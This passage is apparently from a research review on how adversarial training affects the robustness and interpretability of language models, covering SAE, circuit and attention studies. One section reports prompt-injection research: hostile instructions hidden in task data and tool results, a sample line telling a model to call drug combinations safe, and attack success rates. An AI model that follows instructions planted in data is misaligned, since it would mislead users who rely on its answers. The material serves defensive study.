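An early study of BERT, an older language model that developers mostly use to classify text, lacked that evidence. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT while shifting its word embeddings in the direction that raised the loss. For each part of speech, they then found the neurons most associated with it, listed the words that activated those neurons most strongly, and counted how many belonged to that part of speech. For adjectives, the count rose from 2 of 15 words in ordinary BERT to 6 of 10 in the adversarially trained version.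 Across the eight categories they list, it rose from 33 of 71 words to 48 of 73, and they describe the neurons as more "focused". But for past-tense verbs, the count fell from 5 of 5 to 0 of 5.

This kind of training did little to improve robustness. Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned other copies of BERT to judge movie reviews and tested them with four word-replacement attacks. On one set of reviews, the average attack success rate was 62.0 percent for ordinary BERT and 60.5 percent for the adversarially trained version. On another set, the adversarially trained version did worse, at 66.2 percent against 63.8. Copies trained on word replacements did better, with averages of 56.1 to 57.2 percent on the first set and 49.2 to 59.5 percent on the second. The focused neurons were therefore found in models whose training method did not reliably protect against word replacement, and nobody tested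 those particular models against attacks.

### Matching two versions of GPT-2 Small

In a preprint of September 2026, Elimadi, an independent researcher, measured robustness and internal structure in the same models. He continued training seven copies of GPT-2 Small on the same text, one with the ordinary loss and six with the ten-step embedding attack described earlier. The six covered every combination of three attack limits (5, 7.5 and 10 percent) and two shares of attacked text in the loss (20 and 50 percent).

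He had first tried and failed to train models from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens. The ordinary model chose the right name in only 55.4 percent of his test sentences, compared with 99.7 percent for the released GPT-2 Small. The adversarial model was trained against a one-step attack and became robust only to that attack, with a loss of 1.20 under it and 24.70 under the ten-step attack. He therefore started again from the released model, which could already choose the right name, and trained against the stronger attack.

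The test task is indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to detect that John appears twice and choose the other name. Half of the 1,000 sentences introduce Mary first and half introduce John first, so always choosing the first name doesn't work. The metric is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", before the scores are converted to probabilities. Researchers had already mapped a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. All seven models were almost equally good at the task.

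For the main comparison, he chose the most robust model that passed his checks, which was trained with the 10 percent limit and the 50 percent share. The loss increases given earlier, 0.362 nats for this model and 1.642 for the ordinary one, were measured on web text that neither model had trained on, so they reflect general resistance to the attack rather than resistance on the name sentences.

### Activations and active features

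Elimadi trained a separate SAE on each model's activations at the input to a late layer. Each SAE had 12,288 features for 768 dimensions and used an average of 32 per token. The mean squared error was 1.160 for the ordinary model and 1.129 for the robust one, a reduction of 2.65 percent. The reduction is small but consistent, because three SAEs with different random starts gave errors that did not overlap between the models. Smaller activations in the robust model can't explain it, because the gap grew to about 12 percent in the main pair of SAEs when he rescaled all activations to the same length.

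He then counted how many SAE features were active at the three names or the last word of the sentences. The ordinary model had 1,612 such features and the robust one had 1,196, or 26 percent fewer. To estimate how much each feature contributed to the answer, he used attribution patching:

$$A_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \frac{\partial Y}{\partial f_{i,t}}\,\big(f^{\text{clean}}_{i,t}-f^{\text{corrupt}}_{i,t}\big)\Big]$$

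Y is the logit difference, and f is the strength of feature i at position t. The "clean" value comes from the original sentence and the "corrupt" value from a version with the two names swapped. The formula multiplies the change in a feature by how strongly Y responds to that feature. A feature that is equally active in both versions scores zero, because it can't help distinguish Mary from John.

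In the ordinary model, 343 features accounted for 90 percent of the total attribution, compared with 276 in the robust one. These are 21.3 and 23.1 percent of each model's active features, so attribution was no more concentrated in the robust model. A person would have fewer features to inspect there because fewer were active. Elimadi also switched off the most important features one at a time and measured how far the model's whole output changed, to test whether the features affect only the name task or much else as well. The two models did not differ reliably on this measure.

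Because these results depend on how well an SAE works, he also measured how the variance of the activations falls from the most variable direction to the least:

$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$$

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th direction, and a larger α means that fewer directions hold most of the variance. (This α is unrelated to the share of attacked text in the loss.) The average exponent was 0.923 in the ordinary model and 0.987 in the robust one. By this formula, the variance of the 600th direction would be 1.4 percent of the variance of the 6th in the ordinary model and 1.1 percent in the robust one. The robust model's activations were somewhat more compact by this measure, which does not use an SAE.

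Across all seven models, as robustness rose, the number of active features, averaged over three SAEs, fell steadily from 1,601 to 1,182, and the exponent rose steadily. SAE error followed robustness less closely. At each attack limit, the model trained with the larger share of attacked text was more robust but had a slightly higher error. With the 5 percent limit, raising the share from 20 to 50 percent cut the attack-induced loss increase from 0.655 to 0.494 nats but raised the error from 1.132 to 1.143. All six adversarially trained models still had lower error than the ordinary model, whose error was 1.153 under the same SAE setting.

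### Circuit size and the faithfulness demanded

A model with fewer active features could still combine them in a complicated way, so Elimadi also compared circuits. He treated GPT-2 Small as a graph of 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 blocks of neurons called MLPs). Each of the graph's 32,491 edges carries one component's output to another component or to the final answer.

The direct way to test an edge is to replace its signal with the one from the swapped sentence and see how much the answer changes. Doing this separately for 32,491 edges would be slow, so he used edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from a few runs of the model:

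$$s_{u\to v}\approx\big(z_u^{\text{clean}}-z_u^{\text{corrupt}}\big)\cdot\nabla_v Y$$

The first factor is the change in the output of the sending component u between the two sentences. The second is the gradient, which measures how strongly the score Y responds to a small change in the input to the receiving component v. A single gradient can give a poor estimate if that response changes between one sentence and the other, so he used a variant that averages gradients at five points between them.

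He ranked the edges by the size of these estimates, positive or negative, and kept the top k at their values from the original sentence. Every other edge got its value from the swapped sentence. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean})-Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

A circuit that restores the full original score has F = 1, and one that restores nothing has F = 0. Suppose the whole model scores Mary 4 points above John on the original sentence and 4 points below him on the swapped one, so Y is 4 and then −4. A circuit that scores Mary 2.8 points above John has F = (2.8 + 4)/8 = 0.85. One that scores her 1.6 points above him has F = 0.70 and still gives the right answer, but with less than half the original margin. The formula divides by each model's own range, so a model does not automatically get a lower F just because it is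 less confident in its answers.

The table lists the smallest number of edges, from a fixed grid of values, at which each model reached a given faithfulness. "Second corpus" marks a repeat of the whole comparison on FineWeb, a different collection of web text.

| Edges needed | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Most robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
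| Three other robust models that passed the checks | 512–1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 2,000 |
| Ordinary model, second corpus | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Robust model, second corpus | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In the main comparison, the ordinary model looks simpler at 70 percent faithfulness, the two models tie at 85 percent, and the robust model looks much simpler above that. At 95 percent, the robust model needs an eighth as many edges as the ordinary model, whose 16,000 edges are about half of the whole graph and so hardly form a separate circuit. The average over the whole curve favours the ordinary model, with an area under the curve of 0.87 compared with 0.60 for the robust model.

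The faithfulness of circuits of different sizes explains the reversal:

| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Most robust model | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In both models, about 1,000 edges, or 3 percent of the graph, reproduce most of the behaviour. The rest of the ordinary model's behaviour is spread thinly over many edges. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 edges adds only 4 points of faithfulness, while the robust model gains 6 points going from 1,000 to 2,000.

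Which model is easier to understand therefore depends on why someone is examining it. A researcher who wants the main mechanism has about the same amount to inspect in either model, but an auditor who has to rule out minor influences has far less to inspect in the robust one. If the hospital's model worked like the ordinary GPT-2, the weak signal from a mention of kidney disease might be carried by some of the thousands of edges that an 85 percent circuit leaves out.

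The ordinary model's lead at 70 percent is less reliable than the robust models' lead at 90 and 95 percent, which appeared in every comparison, including those with the two adversarially trained models that failed Elimadi's robustness check. At 70 percent, one of the other robust models tied with the ordinary model at 512 edges, and on the second corpus the robust model needed fewer edges. Elimadi also doesn't count anything below 85 percent as a circuit, because it reproduces the behaviour too poorly.

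### How far the circuit result can be trusted

The exact ratios are less certain than their direction because the grid of edge counts roughly doubles at each step. A reported 4,000 means the model reached the threshold somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 edges. If faithfulness rises steadily between grid points, the ordinary model needs 2 to 8 times as many edges at 90 percent and 4 to 16 times as many at 95 percent.

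Small changes to the rule also affect the size of the gap. With 2,000 edges, the ordinary model was about one point short of 90 percent, so an 89 percent threshold could have halved the reported gap. The robust model reached 97 percent with 2,000 edges but fell to 92 percent with 4,000. This can happen because the ranking ignores signs, so a larger circuit may include edges that push towards the wrong name. If an auditor required faithfulness to stay above 95 percent at every larger size on the grid, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the ordinary one 16,000, a ratio of 2 instead of 8. The robust model still needs fewer edges under both changes.

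The replications are not fully independent, because all six adversarially trained models in the main set are compared with the same ordinary model. If that model had an unusually long tail of weak edges, all six would look good beside it. The only other ordinary model comes from the second corpus. Elimadi did not repeat the ordinary training with other random seeds, and he measured circuits on one set of 200 sentences without resampling. The result also depends on one search method. He tried a newer variant, but its circuits had a negative area under the curve in both models, and he could not rule out a bug in his implementation.

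F(k) also can't detect all redundancy, because it measures whether a circuit is sufficient. If either of two pathways can produce the answer, one is enough to reach full faithfulness, so the circuit looks small even though the model contains a backup. Elimadi looked for backups by removing components together. The resulting circuits had only 10 to 14 components and were far below 85 percent faithfulness, so the test can't establish whether redundancy affects the larger circuits. His results count against the prediction that robust training must produce larger circuits, but a robust model could still contain more backups than an ordinary one.

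Another problem is that the robust model was worse at the second task, Greater-Than, which uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should predict a number above 32. The score is the total probability of later years minus the total probability of the others. It was 0.706 for the released GPT-2 Small and 0.671 after ordinary continued training. For the adversarially trained models, it fell almost steadily as robustness increased, from 0.609 to 0.442. The robust model again needed fewer edges at 95 percent faithfulness, 2,000 compared with 8,000, but part of that difference could reflect its weaker skill.

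This loss also affects how to read the SAE results. The models were equally accurate on the name sentences, so comparing their circuits and active features on those sentences is reasonably fair. But Elimadi measured SAE error on general web text, where the models may not have been equally skilled. A model that has lost some of its knowledge has less to represent, so its activations may be easier to reconstruct. The same objection applies to the exponent. The superposition theory predicts this loss of knowledge if adversarial training removes weak features first, as Elimadi had found in his toy network a month earlier.

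The experiment also tested robustness only to attacks that shift embeddings, not to attacks that change words. Altinisik and colleagues found that BERT models trained against embedding attacks gained little robustness to word replacement. Their attack limits and training differ from Elimadi's, so his models might do better, but he did not attack them with real text. Researchers use similar training on chat models, which are far larger than GPT-2 Small and perform far more complex tasks than choosing between two names.

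### Training for single-meaning features

If less overlap between features makes a model robust, training for interpretability should also improve robustness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Interpretability*, mainly on image models. They wanted monosemantic features, meaning that each dimension of the representation responds to one concept instead of several unrelated ones. To get them, they either trained the network to use only non-negative values, which makes its representation sparse, or added an SAE to an already trained network.

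They then froze the features and trained a simple classifier on them to test how wrong labels affected its accuracy. On pictures from 100 classes with all labels correct, accuracy was 66.8 percent with ordinary features and 66.7 percent with non-negative ones. When each training picture had a 90 percent chance of a wrong label, accuracy was 34.4 percent with ordinary features, 48.1 percent with non-negative features and 45.9 percent with SAE features. Single-meaning features also helped when the researchers added random noise to the test pictures or replaced photographs with sketches.

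Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage with a small example. Two concepts have strengths x₁ and x₂, and the task is to say which is stronger. A monosemantic representation with only one dimension stores x₁ alone. A polysemantic one stores x₁ − x₂. They measure how well a representation ν separates the two classes by

$$J(\nu)=\frac{|\mu_0-\mu_1|}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1}$$

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the averages of ν in the two classes and σ₀ and σ₁ are its standard deviations. With correct labels, J is 10.2 for the polysemantic representation and 6.2 for the monosemantic one, since the difference includes information about both concepts. Wrong labels reduce J faster for the polysemantic representation, and once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the monosemantic one separates the noisy classes at least as well.

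The example is weaker support than it first appears, because J is only a proxy for accuracy. The difference x₁ − x₂ is positive exactly when the first concept is stronger, so a classifier with its threshold at zero would always be right. Wrong labels may make that threshold harder to learn, but they don't remove the information from the difference. The monosemantic representation discards x₂, so a classifier using it can't always be right, even with correct labels.

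Random noise is also a different test from an attack, because most of the interference it causes cancels out. The results on noisy labels and images therefore do not establish that monosemantic features protect against worst-case attacks. In the version published in 2025, Zhang and colleagues narrowed their claim to say that monosemanticity leads to more robust decision boundaries "under noise".

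Their one experiment on a language model concerns what happens to safety during fine-tuning. They started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which its developer had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and compared two ways of fine-tuning it. The usual one, LoRA, leaves a layer's original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small addition, the product of two narrow matrices A and B. Their version, MonoLoRA, sets negative values in the added part to zero:

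$$y_{\text{LoRA}}=W_0x+ABx,\qquad y_{\text{MonoLoRA}}=W_0x+\sigma\big(A\,\sigma(B\,\sigma(x))\big)$$

The function σ is the ReLU. A separate model then scored replies to prompts from a safety dataset for harmful content, where lower scores are safer. The original chat model scored 4.83. After fine-tuning on a task of judging whether sentences are positive or negative, the LoRA model scored 7.90 and the MonoLoRA model 3.53. MonoLoRA was also more accurate on the task, at 94.8 percent compared with 92.8. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the difference in safety nearly disappeared, with scores of 6.12 and 6.04.

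Nobody in this experiment searched for prompts that would make the models fail. The experiment also doesn't measure interpretability directly. Zhang and colleagues found that 37 to 46 percent of the values inside the MonoLoRA addition were zero, but sparse values can still have several meanings. Safety on the first task might have improved because the restricted addition changed the original model less, whether or not the addition's features are easier to understand.

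### Building interpretability into a language model

Developers can also build a model so that part of its computation uses concepts with human-readable names. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe one such model, Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, released the 8-billion-parameter model. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can produce several at once.

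Just before the output, a concept module rewrites the hidden activations as a sum of three parts. One part comes from known concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000 labelled topics and styles. Another comes from a much larger number of unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The last is a residual that contains whatever is left. Since the output step only multiplies and adds, the raw score of any token y splits exactly into the same three parts:

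$$\text{score}(y)=W_y\cdot\hat{k}+W_y\cdot\hat{u}+W_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

Here k̂ is the contribution of the known concepts, û is the contribution of the unknown ones, ε is the residual, and W_y is the output weights for token y. If the concept "drug interactions" adds 2.0 to the raw score of the word "unsafe", removing that concept at the module, with everything else unchanged, lowers the score by exactly 2.0. Ordinary attribution methods usually have to estimate this effect.

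The contributions are exact only from the concept module onward. If "drug interactions" is active because the model responded to one drug name but not the other, the module records the concept's contribution but not the mistake behind it. Tracing that mistake requires input attribution or a study of the layers below. A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. Its numerical contribution would be correct, but a person who relied on the name would misunderstand it. They say that their definition of interpretability does not cover every neuron or attention head.

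Their experiments mainly test whether the module makes a model less capable. They trained autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the module reduced capability slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale. Their interpretability measures improved with scale. Larger models predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and relied more on concepts than on the residual. These improvements partly reflect what the training rewards, because the loss includes a term for predicting the labelled concepts and the training discourages use of the residual.

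Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models come from other developers and differ in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept module. The experiments with and without the module are better evidence of that effect, although the developer ran them and chose the measures.

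The results of Madsen and colleagues weaken the argument that an interpretable language model must be much less capable. No section of their paper deals with adversarial attacks, however, so it remains unclear how such a model would behave under attack. An attacker might change the answer by activating the wrong concepts, in which case the module could help expose the attack, or might find a prompt that changes the answer while the named concepts look normal. The explanations themselves can also be vulnerable, since small changes to an input can alter the concepts an SAE detects even when the underlying activations barely change.

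## Evidence from attention patterns and word-importance scores

Theory does not settle whether robust training makes a language model's attention more diffuse. If it does, the model may become less traceable, meaning that a person has to inspect more inputs or internal parts to account for an output. But some questions require diffuse attention. Suppose the hospital's model gives each of two drug names 0.45 of its attention and the word "safe" the remaining 0.10. The attention entropy over these three items is 0.95 nats. Under attack, the model gives 0.90 to a hostile line in a leaflet and 0.05 to each drug name, which lowers the entropy to 0.39. The first pattern is more diffuse because the question cannot be answered properly from only one of the drugs. A useful test therefore has to measure both how concentrated attention is and which inputs receive it.

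### Training a model to separate instructions from data

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* measures attention in a model that resists hostile instructions and in one that does not. An ordinary model receives a pharmacist's question and an uploaded leaflet as one stream of tokens, with no built-in marking of which parts to follow. Researchers at IBM developed LLMON (LLM Object Notation), which puts each instruction, document and tool result in a labelled block with its own identifier. A separate execution block names the instruction to carry out and the data to use. If the leaflet contains the sentence "call every combination safe", that sentence sits in a data block, and the model should read it without following it. Six reserved tokens mark the structure, and an attacker can't assemble them from ordinary text.

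The researchers trained two base models, Granite-4.1 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 4.4 million examples in this format. In some, they added one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant passages without changing the correct answer. Another 130,000 examples had a hostile instruction inside the material the model had to read, and the correct answer did not follow it. Reinforcement learning followed, and the last stage used about 1,000 pairs of the model's own responses to tool results that contained hostile instructions. This is adversarial training only in a loose sense, because the procedure does not search for the worst attack on the model at each step.

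They compared each model with one of the same size trained on matching material in an ordinary chat format. Two published benchmarks hide hostile instructions in task data or in the results of software tools. The company's security team also made about 15,000 attack prompts from 808 starting prompts.

| Attack success rate | 3B, ordinary | 3B, LLMON | 8B, ordinary | 8B, LLMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
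| Benchmark: hidden in task data | 100.0% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 0.02% |
| Benchmark: hidden in tool results | 99.2% | 5.6% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| Security team: hidden in input | 97.2% | 15.4% | 99.3% | 20.2% |
| Security team: direct request | 82.4% | 62.9% | 90.8% | 67.3% |
| Security team: long conversation | 85.0% | 72.0% | 85.0% | 63.0% |

The gain in robustness is large when the attack arrives as data but much smaller when the attacker is the user, because the hostile request is then the instruction named in the execution block. The models also look safer on the published benchmarks than under the security team's own attacks.

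The researchers analysed attention only in the 3-billion-parameter pair. Both models averaged 66.7 across six categories of general ability, including mathematics and code, so a general loss of skill can't explain the differences in their attention.

### Where the attention went

The attention test used prompts with several instructions, of which the execution block named one. For each layer, the researchers added up the attention that the last generated token gave to each passage and calculated an instruction focus ratio:

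$$\text{IFR}=\frac{A(I_t)}{A(I_t)+A(I_d)}$$

Here A is the total attention that a set of passages receives, I_t is the right instruction, and I_d is the set of competing ones. If the right instruction gets 0.30 and two competing ones get 0.06 and 0.04, the ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 75 percent. If attention did not depend on the execution block, three equally long instructions would give a ratio of about 33 percent. A second ratio measures the same thing for data passages. Leakage is the share of all attention that goes to competing instructions and irrelevant data.

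The table shows averages over the test prompts at five of the model's later layers.

| Measure and model | Layer 25 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 | Layer 34 | Layer 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right instruction, LLMON | 86.5% | 87.2% | 63.8% | 75.8% | 28.0% |
| Right instruction, ordinary | 25.8% | 37.7% | 15.3% | 26.3% | 17.2% |
| Right data, LLMON | 59.1% | 62.2% | 53.9% | 57.9% | 47.0% |
| Right data, ordinary | 38.0% | 36.6% | 37.2% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
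| Leakage, LLMON | 8.6% | 6.3% | 12.2% | 6.4% | 13.7% |
| Leakage, ordinary | 44.9% | 34.9% | 40.6% | 47.2% | 39.7% |

The model that resists hidden instructions concentrated more attention on the right instruction than the comparison model did at all five layers examined. The difference was largest in the late middle of the network and small at layer 39, the last one, so inspecting only that layer would have missed most of the effect. In one prompt traced through every layer, the two models looked alike for the first twenty layers and differed sharply from layer 22 onward. Focus on the right data improved less than focus on the right instruction.

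These ratios do not measure entropy, and the two can move in different directions. The traced prompt contained three instructions ("summarize", "count the words" and "translate") and two data passages, and its execution block named the counting instruction. At layer 31, the LLMON model gave 23.4 percent of its attention to the counting instruction, 23.0 percent to the relevant data and 35.6 percent to the execution block and other structure. The published ratios imply that the two competing instructions together received about 9.4 percent and the irrelevant data about 8.7 percent. The ordinary model gave 47.5 percent to one competing instruction, 21.8 percent to the other and only 14.5 percent to the counting instruction.

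Over these six groups (three instructions, two data passages and the structure), the entropy is about 1.54 nats for the LLMON model and at most 1.44 for the ordinary one. At this layer, the robust model's attention was slightly more diffuse across passages, but it was also far better directed. It was divided between an instruction, the data for that instruction and the structure linking them, while the ordinary model's attention was concentrated on the wrong instruction. This is one prompt at one layer, and entropy over individual tokens could give a different result. Still, it shows that higher entropy does not always make an answer harder to explain.

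The leakage figures are less reliable than the focus ratios. For the traced prompt, the researchers report leakage of 9.9 percent for the LLMON model and 49.9 percent for the ordinary one. But applying their definition of leakage to the attention shares gives about 18 percent and at least 69 percent, respectively. The LLMON model leaks less either way, so the discrepancy affects only the size of the difference.

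A bigger problem is that both models received the same tagged prompts, but the comparison model had not been trained on what the tags mean. Nothing in its training indicated that the execution block selected the counting instruction, so its low focus ratio may reflect unfamiliarity with the tags more than a lack of robustness. A model trained on the tags but without competing or hostile instructions would have been a better control.

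The researchers also did not test whether attacks succeed on the prompts where the focus ratio is low. They describe the link between attention and output as a correlation and do not claim that the change in attention caused the resistance. The results do show that a model can become much more robust to hidden instructions while its attention becomes easier to match to the intended instruction, which one would not expect from the diffusion argument.

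### Attention and explanations in older text classifiers

Two older studies also tell against the diffusion argument, though both used small classifiers and date from before today's chat models. Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, worked with recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, and attacked the attention itself. Such a network gives each word a score and converts the scores into attention weights. During training, the attack shifted the scores in the direction that raised the loss fastest:

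$$r=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_{\tilde a}L$$

Here ã is the list of scores, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and ε is the size of the attack. A second version of the attack used the differences between words' scores to sharpen the contrast between words.

Kitada and Iyatomi then compared two measures of each word's importance, its attention weight and a gradient-based score. On short movie reviews, the correlation between the two was 0.652 after ordinary training, 0.852 after training against the first attack and 0.876 after training against the second. Across ten datasets, training against the first attack raised the correlation in nine, and training against the second raised it in all ten. Training against shifted word embeddings, which is closer to the method in Elimadi's experiment, raised it in eight.

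Unlike adversarial training, adding random noise to the attention scores lowered the correlation in eight of the ten datasets. The noise still improved predictions. On the movie reviews, for example, it raised the F1 score, which reflects both false positives and false negatives, from 79.3 to 81.9. Better predictions or disturbance during training therefore can't alone explain the closer agreement after adversarial training.

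The claim that the first attack made attention focus on a few words is based on an example sentence, not on average entropy or a similar measure. Kitada and Iyatomi found that accuracy stayed nearly constant when they varied the size of the attack during training, but they did not attack the trained networks with altered texts, so their results don't show whether the networks resist such attacks.

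Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, did attack the finished models. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design, to classify texts. During training, they ranked the words in each text by importance, measured by the size of the gradient, and replaced the important ones with synonyms until the prediction changed. In another version, a language model proposed replacements that fit the surrounding sentence. These can change the meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good" in a review, and the training then teaches the classifier the wrong label.

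Training on synonyms cut the success rate of the same attack on BERT from 42.9 to 12.7 percent on one set of movie reviews. Yoo and Qi also tried four attacks from earlier work. These attacks succeeded less often in 59 of 64 comparisons across both training methods, both models and four datasets, although many of the reductions were small.

To score explanations, Yoo and Qi used LIME, a method that alters a text many times, records the model's predictions and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. They then measured comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's confidence when the highest-weighted words are removed, and averaged it over removals of one to ten words. They treat a higher score as a sign of a more interpretable model.

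| Training | BERT, IMDB reviews | BERT, short reviews | BERT, Yelp | RoBERTa, IMDB reviews | RoBERTa, short reviews | RoBERTa, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| Attacks with synonyms | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |
| Attacks with words that fit the context | 9.12 | 32.17 | 11.14 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −1.13 |

The explanation score rose in all six cases after training on synonyms and fell in five of six after training on words that fit the context. Accuracy on clean text also rose in all six cases after training on synonyms, and it fell in all six after training on words that fit the context, so the two measures moved in the same direction in 11 of 12 comparisons. The explanation score may therefore partly reflect how skilled or confident each model was, and these results alone don't establish that the choice of attack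 determines whether robustness helps or harms interpretability.

Some of the scores are also hard to believe. RoBERTa's are close to zero, which would mean that removing the ten most important words from a review barely affected the model's confidence, even though it classified 95 percent of the IMDB reviews correctly. When Yoo and Qi enlarged BERT's training set with text translated into German and back, the score on short reviews dropped from 33.43 to 0.39, while accuracy barely changed. Either that number is a misprint or the score can fall sharply for reasons unrelated to how the model uses words.

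### Whether results on images carry over to text

Cresswell (2025) takes the opposite view in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, arguing that methods for improving fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability or uncertainty measurement often damage one of the others. Cresswell accepts that adversarial training often makes the features of image classifiers easier for people to interpret. But he argues that robust features in other kinds of data do not match human perception in the same way, so adversarial training can make a model's behaviour unexplainable and its explanations less faithful.

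This makes sense because the non-robust features that adversarial training discourages in image classifiers are pixel patterns that nobody sees, whereas words are visible. A text classifier that relies on one drug name already relies on something a person can read, but the name alone is not enough evidence.

The evidence Cresswell cites is much weaker than the claim. Cresswell's only source for the statement that adversarial training can reduce the fidelity of explanations is *Advancing Explainability of Adversarial Trained Convolutional Neural Networks for Robust Engineering Applications*, by Dehua Zhou and colleagues (2025). Engineers mainly use convolutional networks for images, so the article does not supply the missing evidence about language. For the difference between images and other data, Cresswell cites two papers, one on attacks against reading-comprehension systems and one on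 attacks against speech recognition. Cresswell also set out to collect harmful interactions and says that beneficial ones exist. The objection is a good reason to test language models separately, but it does not establish that robust training makes them harder to explain.

### Whether attention explains an output

The results on attention matter only if attention weights reveal what determined an output, and in 2019 researchers disputed whether they do. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that they often do not. As Kitada and Iyatomi recount, Jain and Wallace found that the attention weights of recurrent networks often did not correlate with gradient-based importance. They also found that very different attention weights could lead to nearly the same prediction.

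This can happen because an attention layer combines the information stored at each position, and several positions can store the same information. Suppose a network has read "warfarin with aspirin" and the positions of both drug names contain the signal "dangerous pair" with a strength of 1. Attention weights of 0.9 on warfarin and 0.1 on aspirin give a combined signal of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Judging by the weights, warfarin mattered more in the first case and aspirin in the second, but the output is the same.

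Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding alternative weights does not make the original ones wrong. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights one text at a time, without training a model to produce them. In one test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler model, and weights from ordinary training helped it more than deliberately different ones.

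Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. Jain and Wallace compared how attention and gradients ranked the words, so many unimportant words could change places and lower the correlation. Kitada and Iyatomi instead used Pearson's correlation, which depends more on the few words with large values. With this statistic, even their ordinary networks had correlations of 0.387 to 0.891, depending on the dataset. A high correlation is still not proof that either measure is right, since both could miss the same cause.

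The dispute affects how much the LLMON results can tell us. By layer 25 of a language model, the representation at each word's position contains information that earlier layers brought in from many other words, so attention to the tokens of the counting instruction is not necessarily attention to that instruction alone. A stronger test would block attention to those tokens at layers 25 to 34 and check whether the model stops following the instruction. If the answer stayed the same, the higher focus ratio would be a poor guide to what produced the answer.

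### Why removal scores mislead across models

Removing words is closer to a causal test than reading attention weights, because the experimenter changes the input and observes the result. But it has a fault that bears directly on the claimed trade-off. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, studied a score called fidelity. An attribution method ranks the tokens of a text, and the experimenter replaces them with an "unknown" token, most important first, until the model changes its label:

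$$\text{Fidelity}=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{C_k}{N_k}$$

K is the number of texts, N_k is the number of tokens in text k and C_k is the number the experimenter had to mask. If the label never changes, C_k equals N_k and the text scores zero.

Suppose two models correctly label a ten-token warning as "unsafe", and the attribution method ranks the tokens perfectly for both. The first model relies on one phrase and changes its label after three tokens are removed, so its fidelity is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The second also uses another phrase that gives the same warning, so it changes its label only after eight tokens are removed, and its fidelity is 0.2. The second model scores lower only because it tolerates missing words, which is a form of robustness. Using fidelity to measure interpretability would therefore show a trade-off between interpretability and robustness even if none existed.

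Crothers and colleagues found differences of this kind between BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. The two were almost equally good at the task, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but fidelity was 30.4 percent for BERT and 11.8 percent for RoBERTa. BERT kept its original label throughout the masking for 9 percent of the comments, compared with 86 percent for RoBERTa.

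The zeros for these comments account for the whole ranking. Without them, the average fidelity would be about 33 percent for BERT and 84 percent for RoBERTa. These averages show that the original score mostly measures how often the label changes, though they don't prove that RoBERTa has better explanations, because they cover different comments. About 91 percent of the comments in this dataset are harmless, and a harmless comment normally stays harmless when words are removed. RoBERTa was usually right to keep its label, but it got a lower score for doing so.

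Models can also react unpredictably to masked text. In one example, a BERT-type classifier gave a phrase praising a film's "beautiful images" a 99.1 percent probability of being positive. Masking the three most important words reduced this to 71.7 percent, but masking two more raised it to 94.8 percent, although less of the praise remained. The phrase scored zero because the label never changed, even though the attribution method had found the right words.

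Scores that measure the fall in probability, such as the one Yoo and Qi used, have a related problem because models differ in how their confidence responds to damaged text. Yoo and Qi suggested that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT because its scores were much lower. Crothers and colleagues reject this inference and attribute the gap to how each model reacts to masking.

Crothers and colleagues also tested adversarial training more widely, using two models, four datasets and four attacks to train 32 classifiers. On the two datasets of toxic comments, fidelity on clean text rose in all 16 classifiers, in one case from 5.0 to 86.9 percent. On movie reviews and tweets about climate change, it rose in 7 classifiers and fell in 9, by less than 4 points each time. The researchers conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity.

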